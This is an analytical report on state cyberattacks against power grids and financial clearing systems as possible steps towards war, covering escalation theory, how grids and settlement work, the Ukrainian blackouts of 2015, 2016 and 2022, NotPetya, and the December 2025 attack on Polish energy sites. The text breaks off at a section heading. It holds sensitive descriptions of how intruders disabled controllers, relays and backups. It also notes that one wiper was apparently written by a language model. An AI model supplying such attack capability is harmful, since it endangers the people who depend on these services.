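# Cyberattacks on power grids and financial clearing systems as early steps in conflict between states, and how AI changes the risk

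## How a cyberattack on a grid or a clearing system can be a step towards war

A cyberattack on critical infrastructure uses computers to disrupt or damage a service that a society depends on, such as electricity or payments. Since 2011, states and groups linked to them have cut power in rival countries, disabled bank services and set up hidden access to foreign utilities' computer systems. Open war has usually not followed, but governments still fear these attacks, partly because a blackout or a frozen payment system could be the start of a military campaign, and the victim may have only hours to decide whether it is. AI systems that can carry out parts of an intrusion have increased this fear, since they might make attacks more frequent or harder to interpret.

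### The escalation ladder

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from nuclear strategy. Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965, reissued 2010) described conflict between two states as a ladder from mild pressure to all-out war, with decisions to make at each rung before the conflict escalates further. Five years earlier, Kahn had written about escalation as though nobody could control it. Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon* recounts how the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis, which happened in between, suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step.

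Kahn's ladder has 44 rungs, starting with diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations, reaching large conventional war at rung 12 and ending in uncontrolled nuclear war. Rung 8, "harassing acts of violence", covers more or less illegal acts that frighten, confuse or exhaust an opponent, some of them through "clandestine or unattributed channels". An anonymous cyberattack on a power company fits that description closely, although Kahn did not have computers in mind. Rung 7 is harassment within the law, and rung 9 is a direct military confrontation. Kahn did not intend the ladder as a forecast, and in passages collected by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded, he calls it a "methodological device" and adds that no state has to follow any of the paths up it.

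Analysts generally treat attacks on infrastructure as more serious than spying and less serious than armed force. The line between spying and attack follows a distinction in Lin's *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012) between exploitation, which copies information and leaves the system working, and attack, which alters, disrupts or destroys information or systems. States routinely spy on one another and mostly tolerate it.

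Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, make the fullest argument that cyberattacks do too little harm, especially in lives lost, to provoke a military response. Their benchmark is Hurricane Sandy, which in 2012 left more than 8.5 million people in the United States without power, some of them for weeks. The long outages caused about 50 of the 159 deaths there, through cold, falls in the dark or fumes from badly placed generators. The paper also cites NotPetya, destructive software that spread worldwide in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. No victim treated it as an act of war. The Sandy comparison is weaker support than the paper suggests. A long blackout does little harm compared with a bombing campaign, but a foreign missile that killed 50 people would count as an armed attack almost anywhere.

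The historical record supports the low placement more firmly. In a survey of incidents from 2000 to 2014 that Borghard and Lonergan cite, rivals mostly answered low-level attacks, and answered them in kind. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) review the academic studies and report little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. Healey's *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After* (2022) reports that, as of March 2022, no state had answered a rival state's cyberattack with physical force. The known physical responses, American drone strikes on Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas hackers in 2019, were against armed groups. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* finds persistent low-level activity against Western infrastructure but no catastrophic nationwide attack.

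That record comes mostly from calm years, so it may not hold in a crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) argues that the same attack can calm one situation and inflame another. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled airstrikes that might have killed 150 people and allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computers instead. Iran did not respond with violence. Healey and Jervis call this effect pressure release, and the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019) similarly describes cyber operations as an "offramp" from crises. But when both sides expect war, each can have a reason to disable the other's networks first, and knowing that the other side has the same reason can push each to attack even sooner.

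A ladder may also not be the right picture. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, point out that Kahn was describing occasional crises, in which any increase in effort would look like a step up. States intrude on one another's networks continuously, and much of that activity never escalates. Cyberspace also has no close equivalent of the line Kahn thought the clearest in war, between using nuclear weapons and not using them. An attack can disable one substation for ten minutes or black out a region for a week, with no obvious point in between where a nuisance becomes something worse.

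Rival states may also disagree about how serious a given act is. Kahn conceded that his ladder reflected Western thinking. Kofman, Fink and Edmonds (2020), in *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management*, found that Russian military writers have their own "deterrence ladder", on which a state inflicts damage in measured doses to make an opponent back down. These writers were mainly discussing missiles and nuclear weapons, but a planner who shares their view could easily regard a short blackout as a measured dose when the victim sees it as the start of a war.

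### Climbing on purpose, by misreading and by accident

Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side regards as significant. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008), a RAND Corporation study, classifies escalation by how it comes about.

In deliberate escalation, the simplest kind, one side raises the level of conflict to gain an advantage, avoid defeat, or punish or warn the other. Kahn listed three ways to do this, which apply readily to infrastructure. The attacker can hit harder, for example by striking more substations or by moving from a commercial bank to a central bank, hit a wider area, or hit the opponent's allies. Morgan and colleagues think the remedy is deterrence, preferably through visible defences that would deny the attacker any gain.

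Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. Spying on a power company could plausibly lead to it. Lin explains that an intruder who wants only information and one who wants to cut the power use the same ways in and exploit the same weaknesses, and differ only in the software they deliver. If the connection runs both ways, the intruder can also later replace spying software with software that cuts the power. A utility that finds an intruder in its network therefore cannot easily tell whether the purpose is spying or attack, and this problem recurs wherever states keep hidden access to rivals' grids.

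The standard remedy is for each side to say which attacks it would regard as serious. Governments have been reluctant to do so because vagueness leaves them free to choose a response. Mishra's *Unclear Thresholds for Escalatory Dynamics in Cyberspace Undermine Deterrence* criticises the American defence strategy of 2022 on this point. The strategy called the risk of inadvertent escalation in cyberspace "particularly high" but proposed nothing to reduce it.

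Accidental escalation happens when an operation has an effect that nobody intended, such as when a bomb hits the wrong building or malware meant for one utility spreads to a hospital in a third country. Lin considers this a particular danger in cyber operations because attackers often know too little about the target to predict what else will fail. Lin adds a fourth type, catalytic escalation, in which a third party attacks one state and makes another appear responsible.

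*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, notes that inadvertent wars, which begin without a decision by political leaders, are rare. The more likely danger is that leaders will misread a cyberattack and decide to respond with force.

### How a grid stays up, and how an attacker can bring it down

A power grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, shows whether the two match. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls, which risks permanent physical damage, according to the US Department of Energy. Automatic systems then disconnect power stations or customers to protect the equipment, and each disconnection shifts the burden to other parts of the grid. Operators must also keep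 the voltage within limits in each region.

In the United States, more than 60 organisations, called balancing authorities, do this work. One of them, PJM, manages the high-voltage flow for more than 67 million people (PJM, *What Happens in the Control Room*, 2026). A system of that size is too large to run by telephone, so sensors in substations report to the control room, and commands travel back to open or close a circuit breaker (a very large switch), adjust a transformer or change a power station's output. Software issues many of these commands without waiting for a person. The controllers that carry them out are part of what engineers call operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. An intruder who can send commands that this equipment accepts can do much of what an operator can.

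An attacker who controls a grid's systems does the least harm by opening breakers to cut off the supply. If nothing is broken, crews can drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand, often within hours. A more destructive attack can use a wiper, software that erases data or disables machines. This can leave operators unable to monitor or control the grid, and staff must then rebuild computers one at a time. Damage to heavy equipment takes longest to repair because large transformers are built to order and can take a year or more to replace. The attacker can also falsify what operators see, so that they overlook a fault or make it worse while trying to correct it.

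The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 provides a benchmark for how long a grid takes to recover, although no attacker was involved. Voltage control failed, and in about 90 seconds Spain and Portugal lost their entire load, 25,638 and 5,900 megawatts respectively, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Power took 12 hours to return in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, stressed when presenting its final report that local developments can affect a whole system. A small intrusion might therefore have a very large effect, and a state that wanted only a small effect could not be sure of getting one.

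Serious attacks on operational technology are also hard to prepare, so a state that wants the option of using one in a crisis has to start long beforehand. Borghard and Lonergan observe that these networks often have no connection to the internet and run custom-built equipment, so an attacker needs detailed knowledge of the specific site, and a routine software update can cut off the attacker's access.

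### How a payment becomes final, and where it can fail

When a customer pays someone at another bank, the customer's bank checks the account and sends a message through a payment network. No money has moved between the banks yet. The next step, clearing, is to work out what each bank owes the others. If customers of Bank A have sent 100 million to customers of Bank B in a day, and 70 million has gone the other way, A owes B 30 million. Settlement is the payment of that debt, usually by moving 30 million from A's account at the central bank to B's. Many countries settle large payments one by one as they arrive, so that unpaid debts don't build up by the end of the day. Trades in shares and bonds are cleared and settled in a similar way, often with a clearing house between buyer and seller so that neither depends on the other's solvency.

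The effect of an interruption depends on where in this chain it occurs. Flooding a bank's website with traffic shuts out customers but leaves their accounts untouched. Disabling the central system that clears payments stops transfers between all the banks that use it, including healthy ones. Delays can spread, because a bank waiting for incoming money may be unable to make its own payments on time.

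Destroying a bank's data does lasting harm only if the backups fail too. Borghard and Lonergan mention the 2013 attack on South Korean banks, attributed to North Korea, in which the attackers destroyed files but the victims recovered fairly quickly.

Falsified records are harder to undo. In February 2016, thieves whom American prosecutors later linked to North Korea sent payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank over Swift, the main international network for bank messages. The orders looked genuine, and the thieves got away with $81 million. Theft leaves a trail, but if an attacker quietly altered balances over several weeks, the backups would contain the errors too. The machines might be running again the same evening, but the banks would still have to compare records with one another before anyone could be sure who owed what.

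### Deniability and reversibility

Two properties make such attacks attractive to a state that wants to apply pressure without a war. Both are matters of degree.

Deniability is the attacker's ability to avoid being held responsible, even when many suspect it. It is strongest when the victim mistakes the outage for an equipment fault, and weakest when everyone knows who did it but the attacker refuses to admit it. For this reason, *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) separates deniability from uncertainty. Russia denied sending the soldiers without insignia in Ukraine, though there was little doubt about where they had come from. Cyberattacks are easy to deny because outsiders struggle to judge the technical evidence, and the victim may be unable to publish it without exposing intelligence sources or weaknesses it has not yet fixed. Even an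 unconvincing denial can be useful to a victim that would rather not retaliate.

Attempts to deny responsibility often fail, because attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack, draws on more than traces left in computers. Lin argues that attribution becomes virtually impossible only when most of these conditions hold together: unfamiliar techniques, no mistakes by the intruder, no other intelligence, no evident motive and no time to investigate. That combination is rare. Lin also describes how an innocent state can be blamed. A government under attack tends to suspect the rival it already distrusts, and if that rival is technically advanced, even a lack of evidence can look like a sign of its skill. Denial also undermines an attack meant as a warning, since the victim has to know who sent it. In Sukin and Hedgecock's experiments with American military cadets, deniable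 attacks made retaliation more likely but milder.

Reversibility is how quickly and completely the attacker or the victim can restore the target to its earlier state. Opening a breaker is highly reversible, while burning out a transformer is much less so. Borghard and Lonergan regard most cyber effects as temporary, except where the attacker destroys data that has no backup. A reversible attack appeals to leaders because it lets them hurt an opponent while leaving room for a later settlement.

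A cyberattack can be hard to reverse because the attacker seldom controls the repair. A state might cut power to cover a two-hour raid and find the city still dark the next day. If it cut power to extract a concession, it might be unable to restore power once the concession came. Deaths during an outage cannot be reversed. An essay in War on the Rocks lists both reversibility and unpredictable effects among the features that limit escalation, but an attacker who cannot predict an effect cannot promise to undo it. Healey warns that once advisers describe cyberattacks as reversible and non-lethal, leaders may approve operations that they would refuse if the weapon were a missile.

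### The legal lines

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. In its 1986 judgment on American actions against Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice treated only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. Under that reading, a state can suffer an unlawful use of force and have no right to respond with force. The United States rejects that reading. A state that suffers something less than an armed attack can still take countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would otherwise be unlawful and are meant to make the attacker stop.

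Governments that have published their views mostly judge a cyberattack by its scale and effects. An attack that kills people or wrecks a power station, as a bomb would, is a use of force and, if grave enough, an armed attack. Governments disagree about a temporary outage that injures nobody and breaks nothing. On a narrow reading, force requires physical harm. France declared in 2019 that an operation without physical effects could still qualify as a use of force, and the Netherlands said the same year that it could not rule this out for an attack with very serious financial or economic effects. Neither specified how long an outage would have to last or how many customers it would have to affect. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the best-known study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, records disagreement among its experts over whether crashing a major stock exchange could be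 an armed attack.

A separate UN norm is broader but weaker. In 2015 a group of government experts, including some from the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. A cyberattack that caused a one-hour blackout would fit that description. But the norm is voluntary, and it covers only activity "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law", so a government that denies breaking the law can also deny breaking the norm.

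Attackers can exploit this uncertainty. In a paper summarised in Air University's *Russian Cyberspace Operations*, Bireley argues that Russia designs its operations to stay below the thresholds for both "use of force" and "armed attack", relying on past American restraint.

### Four questions to ask of any attack

An assessment of a cyberattack starts with its effect: which service stopped, for how many people, and whether the attacker also destroyed equipment or falsified records. The attacker's claims are poor evidence of the effect, and so are early statements by a victim who has reason to exaggerate or understate the damage.

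Recovery time also needs to be defined carefully. Power may return in hours while operators work without their usual controls for weeks, and a bank may reopen before it has reconciled its accounts.

When someone is blamed for a cyberattack, it matters who made the accusation, how soon, and on what evidence. A security company that says it recognises a group's methods is making a different claim from a government that holds another government responsible.

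The last question, what the victim did next, is the hardest to answer from public sources. A government that appears to do nothing may have decided that the attack was not worth a quarrel, or it may have responded in secret. Healey and Jervis, who find that responses have been mild, allow that some may have been secret.

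## Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid, 2015 to 2022

Hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015, December 2016 and October 2022. Investigators attribute all three attacks to Sandworm, a hacking group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The first two took place during a limited war in eastern Ukraine, and the third during Russia's full-scale invasion. Sandworm also released the NotPetya malware in 2017. Russia has not admitted to any of these attacks.

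### December 2015: three regional power companies

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three companies that distribute power. They opened breakers at more than 50 substations and left about 225,000 customers without electricity, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US government research programme. They opened the breakers by hand, using the companies' own software.

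The intruders also tried to slow the repair. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how they erased computers, ruined communication equipment at substations and set backup power supplies to switch off. They also made thousands of calls to one company's call centre so that customers could not report outages, according to E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study for the North American electricity industry.

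The companies switched to manual control, staff closed the breakers on site, and power was back within six hours. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway, two of the investigators, credit the recovery to operators who already knew how to run the grid by hand after lightning strikes and equipment failures. But the companies went without their automation for almost a year.

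The preparation took much longer than the outage. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer dates the start to May 2014, when Sandworm sent infected emails to energy company staff. The group took about five months to reach the control systems and another 14 to learn how to operate them. After 19 months of work, it deprived Ukraine of about 0.015 percent of one day's electricity. The attack could easily have failed if the three companies had acted on the intrusion, which they had all noticed months earlier.

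Ukrainian officials blamed Russia's security services almost immediately. The United States sent a team that included the FBI, and Ukraine worked openly with it, but the alert that followed named no attacker. Some observers thought the attack was revenge for sabotage that had destroyed the power lines to Russian-occupied Crimea a month earlier, but Maschmeyer finds no conclusive evidence of that. Sandworm had started preparing 18 months before the sabotage, so revenge might explain the attack's timing but not the preparation.

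### December 2016: one substation near Kyiv

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, Sandworm cut the power at a single substation belonging to Ukrenergo, the national transmission company. The outage removed about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of Kyiv's consumption according to LMU's lecture notes *Industroyer* (2026). Nobody has published a count of the customers affected, but Maschmeyer calculates from average consumption that the lost power could have supplied about 600,000 households. Staff again switched to manual control and this time restored power in 75 minutes, while most people in the area were probably asleep.

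This time, software opened the breakers. Industroyer, also called CrashOverride, was the first publicly known malware designed to disrupt a power grid. Lee and Conway say Industroyer could do in 45 seconds what took 20 people 45 minutes by hand in 2015. At first it was unclear whether the malware had caused the outage, and E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rated the claim only "possibly true". *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) later used logs and other forensic data to trace how Sandworm had installed the malware in the days before the outage.

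Besides causing the short outage, Industroyer tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. The security company Dragos concluded that Sandworm probably intended the outage as a first step towards physical destruction. The damage would apparently have come when staff turned the power back on, according to the Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*. The attempt failed because Sandworm had got the relays' network addresses wrong.

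The 2016 attack had milder effects than the 2015 attack, but it was apparently meant to do considerably more harm. The fullest account of its purpose did not appear until 2019, long after Ukraine had to decide how to respond.

### NotPetya: an attack that got out of hand

In June 2017 Sandworm shifted its attacks from the grid to the wider economy. It hid the NotPetya malware in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular with Ukrainian businesses. On 27 June the malware began destroying data on infected computers and spreading automatically to others. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the files.

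NotPetya hit banks, power companies, hospitals, airports and government offices across Ukraine. Some banks could not run their cash machines or process card payments, but the electricity stayed on. An expert who worked on the recovery told Maschmeyer that the attack disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine. Maschmeyer puts the cost at about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's 2017 GDP. That estimate is rough because it comes from a Ukrainian news report published less than two weeks after the attack, but the economic damage was clearly far greater than that of the two blackouts.

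NotPetya spread to 65 countries and even hit Rosneft, Russia's state-owned oil company. According to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, but the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million. Maschmeyer concludes that Sandworm lost control of the software, citing a forensic finding that the group had underestimated how far it would spread.

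An attacker who did not care about foreign victims might have left much the same evidence. But Sandworm's next attack, BadRabbit, makes it more likely that the group lost control of NotPetya. BadRabbit came out that October and reused much of NotPetya's code, but victims had to click to install it, and its encryption was reversible. It affected only about 200 targets.

Ukraine blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. Britain and the United States waited until 15 February 2018, when the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences". American sanctions followed in March, including some on GRU leaders. In October 2020 an American grand jury charged six GRU officers over NotPetya, the grid attacks and other operations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts NotPetya's losses at nearly $1 billion for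 just three victims. Britain accused the GRU at the same time, The Moscow Times reported. All six officers lived in Russia, where American courts could not reach them.

### October 2022: hackers and missiles

On 10 October 2022, Russia began a long campaign of missile strikes on Ukraine's power system, and a cyberattack cut power in one Ukrainian city the same day. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes the cyberattack, which was investigated by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Sandworm was in the victim's network by June and may have had access to the control system for up to three months. The part of the attack that affected the grid took perhaps two months to prepare and was possibly ready by 23 September. Two days after the outage, Sandworm released data-wiping malware in the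 victim's office network.

Less is known about the effects of the 2022 attack than about those of the earlier ones. Mandiant did not name the victim, count the customers or explain how staff restored power. SC Magazine's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year* (2023) reports only that the outage lasted less than a day. Ukraine's security service worked with Mandiant, and the British government paid for the investigation. Tomlinson's *Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again* notes that the public first heard of the outage 13 months later.

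The missiles did far more damage than the cyberattack. ZeroSecurity's *Latest Ukrainian Power Outage Linked to Sandworm Cyber Group* (2023) counts 84 cruise missiles and 24 drone attacks across 20 cities, and a single cyberattack in one of those cities. On 18 October President Zelensky said that Russian strikes had destroyed 30 percent of the country's power stations in just over a week. Operators can restore power after a cyberattack by switching to manual control, but this does not help when a transformer has burned out.

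A state that wants a long blackout and does not mind being identified will therefore prefer missiles. It can choose a target at short notice and hit it again the next day. But missiles are expensive, and air defences shoot some of them down. A cyberattack uses no missiles and usually leaves the equipment intact, which matters to an army that hopes to capture a city and use its grid. However, it depends on access that the victim may discover or a missile may destroy, so once the strikes begin, hackers who already have access gain little by saving it.

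Deniability is less useful once two states are openly at war. In this case, though, the missiles may have helped conceal the cyberattack, since they gave people in the city an obvious explanation for a power cut.

It is unclear whether anyone coordinated the cyberattack with the missile strikes. If Sandworm was ready by late September, it may have been waiting for the strikes, but Proska and colleagues lack the evidence to establish a link. They also note that the wiper did not touch the control system, although Sandworm had been trying to remove its traces there, which may mean that different teams within the group were not working together. John Hultquist, Mandiant's chief analyst, thought the cyberattack's purpose was psychological, but with missiles landing the same day, one more short power cut is unlikely to have frightened many people.

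### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer's theory is meant to explain why operations like these achieve so little. Hackers have to work secretly inside a system that someone else designed. This forces them to trade three things against one another:

- **Speed** is the time from the start of the operation to its effect.
- **Intensity** combines how severe the effect is with how many targets it reaches.
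- **Control** is the attacker's command of the target system and of what happens to it.

Maschmeyer argues that an attacker can maximise at most two of speed, size of effect and control, and only by giving up much of the third. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they are more likely to make mistakes and be discovered. Breaking into more computers, or more sensitive ones, also makes discovery more likely. Keeping control takes time and usually means accepting a smaller effect.

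The two attacks of 2017 fit this well. NotPetya took about six months to prepare and spread very widely, but Sandworm could not control it. BadRabbit was better controlled, but it took twice as long to prepare and had little effect. The 2015 blackout also fits, since Sandworm spent 19 months on it but could not stop staff from closing the breakers to restore power. However, Maschmeyer treats that attack as neutralised within six hours, which leaves out the year without automation that followed.

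It is less clear that the 2016 attack supports the claim that more ambitious attacks take longer to prepare. Maschmeyer's figure of 31 months of preparation counts from May 2014, when the first campaign began, so it includes all the work for the 2015 attack. Slowik dates the new intrusion to between January and October 2016, and the first access to the control network to early December. The new intrusion therefore began at most eleven months before the attack, and possibly only two. Writing Industroyer must have taken additional time, but outsiders do not know how much.

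Going by Slowik's dates, Sandworm may have attempted a more destructive attack in less time than the previous year's attack had taken. The attempt failed, as the theory predicts, but because of a basic error that a more careful team might have caught without slowing down.

In 2022 Sandworm apparently caused a short local outage about four months after its first known activity in the network. Proska and colleagues attribute this speed to simpler methods, since Sandworm used software that was already part of the control system. Maschmeyer's five cases, all from 2014 to 2017, included no clear example of an attacker gaining speed at the expense of both intensity and control. The 2022 attack may be a partial example, with less intensity but no obvious loss of control. The loss of intensity cannot be measured without the number of customers affected or the length of the outage.

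Maschmeyer's theory also assumes that all else stays equal, but hackers learn. He doubted that the 2016 attack was a trial run, partly because Sandworm had not used the same tools again. In April 2022, a few months after his article appeared, Ukraine said it had stopped an attack that used a new version of Industroyer, the malware from the 2016 attack. Experience and reusable tools can probably ease the trade-off. AI might too, although Maschmeyer expected it to help defenders as well.

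Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, makes the more modest claim that cyber operations tend to work less well the more urgent and important the goal. The Ukrainian cases support this claim better than they support a strict trade-off. Sandworm caused brief outages after months of preparation, and Russia used missiles when it wanted to disable the whole grid.

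### Why nobody retaliated with force

No public evidence shows that Ukraine answered any of the three grid attacks with force. One explanation is that the attacks were too mild to provoke it. The 2015 attack affected less than one percent of the population, and E-ISAC rated its impact on the overall power system as low. Maschmeyer found that only a few Ukrainian outlets covered it, none of them on the front page, and that the 2016 outage attracted even less attention. Ukrainian soldiers were also already dying in the east of the country, which gave the government a stronger reason to escalate than the grid attacks did.

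Another explanation is that Ukraine had no good way to retaliate. It was much weaker than Russia and had already lost Crimea, and an attack on a Russian power station could have provoked a far larger one. Hacking was a possible response, and a Ukrainian hacker collective did obtain the emails of Surkov, a Kremlin adviser. But there is no evidence that the collective was responding to the blackouts or that the government had asked it to act.

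NotPetya helps to distinguish between these explanations because it also harmed countries with powerful armed forces. The United States and Britain could have retaliated militarily but instead responded with accusations, sanctions and criminal charges, so weakness cannot be the only reason for restraint. NotPetya did serious damage, but its foreign victims could reasonably see their losses as accidental, and any use of force against Russia risks nuclear war.

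Public opinion may have made restraint easier. An essay published by the Hoover Institution in early 2022 cites research in which Americans saw cyberattacks as closer to economic sanctions than to bombs.

The 2022 attack is weak evidence about restraint, because Ukraine was already fighting a full-scale war. The restraint after the 2015 and 2016 attacks seems better explained by their mildness, since the outages were barely news even in Ukraine. That conclusion applies only to attacks that operators could largely undo in an evening. If the 2016 attempt on the relays had worked, Kyiv might have faced a long winter outage and a much harder decision about how to respond. A country at peace, with strong allies, would also have more ways to respond. Poland, a NATO member, was in that position when hackers attacked its energy sector in December 2025.

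## The attack on Poland's energy sector in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company. No customer lost heat or power. In July 2026 the European Union and Britain blamed Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) and announced sanctions on people and companies linked to Russian hacking.

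### What the attackers damaged and what kept running

Most of what is known about that day comes from the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, published on 30 January 2026. The team compares the attacks to arson because the attackers aimed to destroy and never asked for a ransom. It attributes all the attacks it describes to one group and calls them "a significant escalation" over earlier incidents.

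Wind and solar farms feed the grid through substations that usually have no staff, so local grid operators monitor and control them remotely. The attackers disabled the controllers and communication equipment that made this possible, apparently with some automation. They also reset the firewalls, which slowed the repair and erased evidence. The operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing power because they did not need the remote link to do so. Neither of CERT Polska's two reports gives the time it took to restore contact.

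CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well. Even so, losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid in that day's conditions. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* still describes the attack as a milestone, the first major coordinated one on small, scattered power sources. Such sites have tight budgets, depend on remote access and are often too small for security rules to apply. Many also share the same configuration, so a method that works at one may work at dozens.

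The larger of the two heat and power plants supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Between March and July 2025, intruders in its network stole passwords and took a particular interest in the industrial control systems. Intruders were active there again late in the year, and CERT Polska thinks they were probably the same people but could not confirm it. On 29 December they released a new wiper, DynoWiper. Security software stopped it after it had started overwriting files on more than 100 machines. The attackers altered the program and tried again the same day, without success. They also began erasing the disks of some servers.

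Heat and electricity might have continued even if the security software had failed. ESET (2026), the Slovak company whose software blocked the wiper, later reported that DynoWiper had no functions for attacking industrial equipment. The plant might have lost its office computers but kept heating homes, as Ukrainian companies kept supplying power without their automation after the 2015 attack.

The manufacturer had no connection to the other victims, and CERT Polska thinks the attackers chose it because they happened to have a way in. The wiper they used there, LazyWiper, was probably written largely by a language model. One part of it contains nonsensical comments and a method of overwriting files that looks faster than the obvious one but is much slower.

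### The second plant

The most successful of the attacks became public last. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published on 8 August 2026, describes an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At about 7 a.m. the attackers shut down the plant's steam turbine and the system that treats its process water, and locked staff out of the controllers. Staff began restoring them from backups at about 7.30, while the attackers were still in the network. The stoppage was short, and customers did not notice it.

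The staff did not realise they had been attacked. Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, so the company assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day. Otherwise, the stoppage might well have been recorded as a minor accident.

The investigation took more than three months. The staff had restored production quickly by resetting the controllers, but this also erased the controllers' logs. The attackers had wrecked the device they entered through. Investigators traced them back to one of the wind farms, from which the attackers had crossed a private mobile network that the grid operator used to reach remote equipment. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could trace the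 attackers only because one router ran old software that kept its logs after a reset.

The government knew about the second plant well before the public did. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, had already said in January that the attackers hit two heat and power plants (The Hacker News, 2026). But a government that had to choose a response on the evening of 29 December would have had a badly distorted picture, because it would have known about the failed attack on the large plant and might have known nothing about the small plant, where hackers had stopped a turbine. As late as January, ESET said it was not aware of any successful disruption.

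In this case the victim mistook an attack for an accident, which made a calm response more likely. But if a contractor really had tripped a turbine that morning, officials already dealing with 30 attacks could reasonably have mistaken it for another attack, and the most alarming one.

### FSB or GRU

In January ESET attributed DynoWiper with medium confidence to Sandworm, the GRU group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. Drawing on its work for one of the victims, Dragos blamed the attack with moderate confidence on a group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska's report then pointed to a different group, linked to the FSB, that Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Berserk Bear.

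ESET based its attribution mainly on the wiper and how the attackers used it. It found that DynoWiper resembled ZOV, a wiper that it attributes to Sandworm with high confidence and had seen at a Ukrainian financial institution a month earlier. Both wipers skip certain folders and treat large and small files differently, and the attackers spread them through company networks in much the same way. Sandworm had also spied on Polish energy companies for years, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the EU. However, ESET noted that Sandworm had usually concealed its involvement in attacks in Poland, as in 2022, when it disguised an attack on Polish logistics companies as ransomware.

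To identify the attackers, CERT Polska first examined the servers and routers they had hijacked to reach their victims. Traffic records showed that these machines' communications largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had published about Static Tundra. CERT Polska also compared the malware with Sandworm's and found some resemblance, but too little to identify the author. LazyWiper did not help because a language model had written its code, and such code shows few of the habits by which analysts recognise a programmer.

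CERT Polska's evidence seems stronger than ESET's. A group can copy another's methods by reading about them, but it needs access to hijacked machines to use them in an attack. ESET suggested that the findings could be reconciled if another group had broken in and then handed over to Sandworm, as the group UAC-0099 did in Ukraine in 2025. But CERT Polska also found the Static Tundra infrastructure in the destructive stage, including the attempt to erase the servers, so the first group would have had to hand over its infrastructure too. CERT Polska did not rule out that Sandworm took part.

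On 13 July 2026, the European Union's *Cyber / Russia* statement agreed with CERT Polska, blaming the FSB's 16th Centre, its signals intelligence arm, for sabotage at Polish heat and power plants, and Britain did the same. Neither announcement set out the evidence. In August, Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* still attributed the December attack to Sandworm, the group first blamed for it.

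The dispute over which agency was responsible hardly matters for legal responsibility, because a state answers for what any of its agencies do. It matters more for judging what comes next. Sandworm is known for sabotage, while Static Tundra was known for gaining access to energy companies, and CERT Polska notes that nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by the group before. A utility that found Static Tundra in its network in 2024 could reasonably have assumed that it was dealing with spies, but that assumption is much less safe after December 2025.

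Whether one Russian agency or two carried out the attack could also affect how to interpret the Kremlin's role. Two agencies working together would suggest central direction, while one acting alone might only be showing what it can do. Nothing governments have published settles the question.

### What Poland and its allies did

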